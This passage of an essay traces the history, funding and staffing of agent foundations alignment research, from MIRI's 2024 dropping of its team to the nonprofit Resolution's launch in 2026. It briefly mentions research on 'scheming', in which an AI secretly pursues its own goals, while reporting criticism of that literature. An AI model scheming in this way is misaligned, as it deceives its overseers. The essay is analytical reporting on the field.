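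Interpretability researchers also find out sooner than agent foundations researchers whether an idea works, and companies will pay for their skills. More than half of those on the list worked at Anthropic or Goodfire. Comparing the sizes of the two branches cannot separate these advantages from the effects of culture, but it does rule out the simplest version of the complaint, that people avoided alignment because of the kind of people who worried about it.

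### A community that recruits

In about 2023 a group of academics examined how the AI safety community produces and spreads its ideas. They called it an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, and looked at four of its activities: building a following through forums and careers advice, forecasting AI progress, writing research papers and running prize competitions. They argued that several overlapping groups, including effective altruists and people worried about human extinction, had merged into one community whose recruitment and research reinforced each other. As an example, they imagined a student who joins a campus club out of concern about AI, reads books such as *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and then chooses a career accordingly.

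A community like this recruits many people, but it teaches them what to worry about and whose work to read before they start. It could be insular in its ideas and still grow quickly. The academics described one community in depth and deliberately left out others, so they could not show that it was more closed than an ordinary university field, where students also learn from supervisors what is worth reading.

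A 2025 article in Transformer came to a similar view. It said that AI safety researchers, in a hurry and impatient with journals, had built their own system for training people, paying them and publishing their work. The article accepts that this is efficient, and Alex Altair's remark about the trouble of vetting strangers is one of its examples. But it argues that ideas get too little scrutiny and that research concentrates on a few of them.

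After the twentyfold rise in applications, the MATS training programme had become almost as hard to get into as Harvard. David Krueger, a professor of AI in Montreal, recalled that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who had compared the community to a religion looking for converts, now called safety research a "super, super hot topic" in universities.

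The damage Transformer describes is mostly to the quality of research. Specialists in language processing complained that the many new interpretability trainees ignored mainstream academic venues and reinvented existing methods. Critics of research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, pointed out that a small, overlapping set of authors from one tight-knit community had written most of it. They warned of the wishful thinking that had misled ape-language researchers 50 years earlier. Steinhardt and Schwarz had also complained that MIRI's researchers neglected relevant academic work. But interpretability grew very fast while its researchers did the same, so neglecting academic work cannot be enough to keep a field small.

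*Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. When the interviewer asked about the community's big mistakes, common answers included relying too much on theoretical argument, being too insular, putting people off with weird or extreme views, and not thinking independently enough. Many respondents criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available for an interview. All 17 took the danger from AI at least somewhat seriously, so they could only guess at what had put other people off.

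One academic has complained at length in public. *Arguing about LessWrong's engagement with external academic* follows a heated Twitter exchange between Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an academic safety researcher, and Oliver Habryka, an administrator of LessWrong, about how welcoming the site was to outside researchers. They argued over LessWrong's treatment of Hadfield-Menell's work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns what a person wants by working alongside them. Hadfield-Menell started a new thread about it every day for five days. But Hadfield-Menell stayed in alignment, with a group at MIT of about ten researchers, more than the three agent foundations groups combined. A quarrel with the forum matters less to a professor whose salary and students come from elsewhere.

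### One large funder

A large donor can make one branch of a field grow faster than another, regardless of what each is like to join. Richard Ngo argued in 2026 that Open Philanthropy had done this to alignment research. Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI, in 2016, was $500,000. It had given the Future of Life Institute twice as much the year before, and it gave the computer scientist Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley about ten times as much. In 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million, less than a tenth of its AI safety funding that year, which also included almost $10 million for university groups and $30 million for OpenAI.

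Ngo thinks Karnofsky matched the size of each grant to the prestige of the recipient. Ngo's evidence includes a 2017 explanation by Daniel Dewey, the programme officer who had studied MIRI's agenda. Dewey wrote that agent foundations "has not gained much support among AI researchers" and so would not do much to attract new people, and he judged that MIRI was about the right size. Ngo objects that most AI researchers did not yet take the danger of AGI seriously, which made them the wrong people to judge the value of research on it. On this account, agent foundations got less money because it had few supporters, which made it harder to win more.

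Ngo admits he has a stake in the matter, having taken up agent foundations about two years earlier. Several commenters were unconvinced by the argument. Wei Dai replied that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more in 2016, it would have been paying a small team to try to build a self-improving AI. Ngo asked for evidence that this was still MIRI's plan in 2016. Dai cited what Jessica Taylor had told him after 2016 and the plan MIRI had stated in about 2013. As far as he could remember or find, MIRI did not clearly withdraw that plan until much later. Ngo answered that MIRI meant to solve the theory first in any case, so the plan would have failed harmlessly.

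Another commenter, who had contributed the main idea behind the result on cooperating programs, loved agent foundations, calling it an "extremely fun field of math/philosophy", but saw little connection between it and the AI systems that companies are now building. This commenter left it to others to say whether the field deserved money. A third commenter doubted that intelligence was simple enough for theories like those of physics. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or about life before Darwin.

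Funding explains MIRI's own choices less well. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI well over $10 million between 2016 and 2020. In those years MIRI mostly hired programmers for its secret projects and expanded agent foundations much more slowly, and by 2018 it thought money was less of a bottleneck than before. A larger grant might well have gone to the secret projects too. Open Philanthropy alone also can't account for the growth in conference papers, since only 120 of the 2,328 safety papers, about 5 per cent, credited it, though this was far more than credited any other charitable funder.

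Ngo's explanation works better for the world outside MIRI. A mathematician who wanted to work on agent foundations elsewhere would have needed an employer, and nobody with comparable money set one up. Interpretability researchers could choose among companies, universities and nonprofits. According to Transformer, by the time Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, it had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI in under two years.

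### MIRI lets its researchers go

MIRI employed so much of the field that its loss of hope in 2024 did more immediate harm than any donor's doubts. According to the *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), public communication and policy had become MIRI's top priority, but it still supported several technical research programmes. Two months later MIRI (2024) announced that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers.

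Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the agent foundations team and "sponsored" it within MIRI, but AI had advanced so quickly that they no longer expected this kind of work to produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered changing the team's focus, or letting it run itself under MIRI's legal umbrella with separate funding, as another small research group did, but decided it was best to part ways. They called some of the team's work "stellar" and gave lack of time as their only reason for parting.

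MIRI had about ten researchers, more than all the surviving groups combined, so when two people lost hope, roughly half the paid jobs in the field disappeared. Founders can have this effect even if nobody defers to them. If the field had had ten employers, one of them changing its mind would have done much less damage.

When MIRI (2024) posted the news on LessWrong, one reader asked why an organisation that wanted to pause AI would drop research that could benefit from the extra time, and how Garrabrant and Abram Demski would support themselves. A MIRI employee answered that the leaders were glad agent foundations research existed but did not have enough hope in it to keep supporting it themselves. MIRI would continue to sponsor some other alignment research.

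Another reader had drafted an open letter against the decision. After talking to the team, they decided that the researchers would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work and let them set their own budget. The reader spent weeks trying to arrange one, but the team had not settled on a leader or a shared agenda. A new body, the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), applied for money on behalf of several former MIRI researchers and received only a little. A later commenter complained that the field still had no institutional home.

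In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski, posting as abramdemski (2024), wrote that by August he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not found funding. MIRI's decision, and then grant and job applications, had taken up much of the time he would have spent on research that year. Demski had co-written "Embedded Agency", the best-known introduction to the field's problems. If he could not easily find funding, a newcomer with no reputation had good reason, unrelated to the field's manners or vocabulary, to choose other work.

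### The groups that carried on

After MIRI withdrew, the main groups devoted to agent foundations were tiny. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted eight full-time equivalents across Altair's Dovetail, CORAL (led by Vanessa Kosoy) and Orthogonal. Dovetail did take fellowship applications from strangers, though one of the four places went to someone Altair had already worked with.

University researchers are harder to count, partly because they use other names for similar work. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, who has published on both game theory and decision theory, leads a group of about eight that the list puts under multi-agent alignment. Counting that group under agent foundations instead would double the field's listed size.

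Some people worked alone or in pairs. On 1 January 2026, someone who had managed MIRI's communications team began full-time technical research with John Wentworth. They work on natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds would pick out many of the same concepts from the world. The newcomer had a solid background in computer science but needed months of study first. A few hours of explanation from Wentworth provided about a week's worth of material. Wentworth had never properly written down much of what he knew, and one of the newcomer's tasks for the year was to write it up and post it. Twelve years earlier, Muehlhauser had been trying to get Yudkowsky's unwritten knowledge onto paper. The write-ups may eventually help outsiders, but this recruit came from inside MIRI.

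Iliad, a conference on the mathematical and theoretical side of alignment, brought agent foundations researchers together with people who study how neural networks learn. Wentworth singled it out for praise in an essay that dismissed almost all other alignment research as trash. One of the organisers was flattered but thought the essay was unfair to a lot of solid work, and that such scorn would needlessly antagonise people and make it harder to win support for theory. An attitude of isolation, with a "self-satisfied sense of superiority", had long existed around MIRI, and it seemed to the organiser to be getting worse as AI safety became mainstream and rationalists lost influence within it.

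The organiser also quoted Adam Shai, whose small group studies the internal workings of AI models. Shai disagreed with much mainstream research too, but thought critics should show a better way or risk settling into the role of an outsider "who makes no real progress even if they talk about cool stuff".

Others defended the harsh tone. One commenter agreed that empirical safety research was valuable but said that theory was now far more neglected, and saw some value in stating harsh truths. Another asked what a researcher should do after explaining the main obstacles to tens or hundreds of newcomers and watching nearly all of them choose work that avoided those obstacles. That frustration is real, but scorn for empirical work is likely to put off the recruits agent foundations could reach most easily. By 2025 several hundred people were doing empirical safety research. They already cared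 about alignment, and many of them could be doing theory a few years later, as Ngo was.

### Resolution

In June 2026 researchers from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute joined with Timaeus, a small group that applies a branch of pure mathematics to neural networks, to start a nonprofit called Sequent. Clark (2026) reported the launch in *Import AI 461* on 15 June. Two weeks later Geoffrey Irving, who leads the nonprofit's research, announced in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that it was now called Resolution, because a friend had a new startup with the same name. He also advertised its first jobs.

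Irving had been chief scientist at the UK institute and had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Another founder, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, with a large office in Berkeley and other researchers in places such as London and Melbourne. It intends to back many lines of theory and experiment at once, because its founders do not expect any single one to succeed. It also intends to use AI to speed up all of them. It lists agent foundations among its promising areas.

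Resolution soon secured funding. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a $108 million base and a further $52 million that depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. The total is more than ten times what the same funder, under its old name, gave MIRI between 2016 and 2020. The grant took six weeks to arrange and covers every research area, so agent foundations will get only a share.

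Resolution's agent foundations team started with five people: Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat, Jeremy Gillen and Kaarel Hänni. The first three had been researchers at MIRI, and Gillen had worked under Soares in 2023. Gillen explained in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that they will continue in the spirit of the MIRI team. Their first projects are about what concepts are, when one agent should trust another or accept its authority, and how to give game theory better foundations. Gillen agrees with MIRI that the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and he generally gives higher priority to delaying it. He still sees value in "continuing to chip away" at the theory.

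Resolution has removed several obstacles that MIRI put in newcomers' way. It advertises its jobs, pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer, and lets people work outside Berkeley. Unlike MIRI after 2018, it publishes its research by default, once it has checked for results that could be misused. A logician with a good record but no friends in the field has a better chance of a job there than they would have had anywhere in the field before.

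Beginners have less to gain, because Resolution does not currently plan to recruit people who still need a lot of mentoring. Its founders admit that they may make things worse for such people by hiring the experienced researchers who would otherwise train them. Gillen's team expects to hire more experienced researchers first, and interns and junior researchers later. So far the new money has done more to reunite the old team than to bring new people into the field. In most branches of alignment, experienced researchers can come from companies and universities, but in agent foundations nearly all of them have been through MIRI or LessWrong, as the first five hires show.

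That may change as Resolution fills its other posts, and the result will be a fair test of the funding explanation. If many capable strangers apply now that there are well-paid jobs, a lack of money was holding the field back. If they still do not apply, the difficulty of the problems or the reputation of the field becomes a more likely cause. AI will complicate the comparison, because a small team that can use it for much of the mathematics may not need to hire many people.

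### A job offer withdrawn

By Ngo's account, Resolution offered him a post as a staff research scientist in agent foundations in 2026, and he signed. He then mentioned that he wanted to rerun a politics course he had designed, whose topics included racial differences in IQ and anti-white racism. Two of the founders withdrew the offer.

Ngo later talked to Irving, who seemed more concerned about Ngo's posts on Twitter. As Ngo understood it, Irving hoped to hire academics who were new to alignment and worried that they would stay away if they saw such posts. Irving said he would have made the same decision about equivalent left-wing views. These reasons come from Ngo's report of private conversations, though he credited Resolution with making the offer when it already knew he was controversial.

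Critics had long accused the field of alienating academics by doing things its own way, but here an employer gave up an experienced insider partly for fear of alienating them. Ngo thought this was wrong in principle and bad for research. He expects the same laws of agency to apply to societies and machines, which would make politics and sociology relevant evidence. He also thinks places such as early LessWrong were productive because they encouraged strange ideas.

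Readers disagreed about the decision. One thought that Resolution was right to worry about how Ngo's attitudes would affect colleagues and funders. Another accepted that some candidates would be put off, but saw the decision as a bad sign for an organisation whose staff would need to consider ideas that made other people uncomfortable. A third thought it was a sensible way to become more welcoming to academics with no background in rationalism or effective altruism. It is unknown how many academics would have minded, and Ngo did not get the impression that any particular candidate had raised the matter with Irving.
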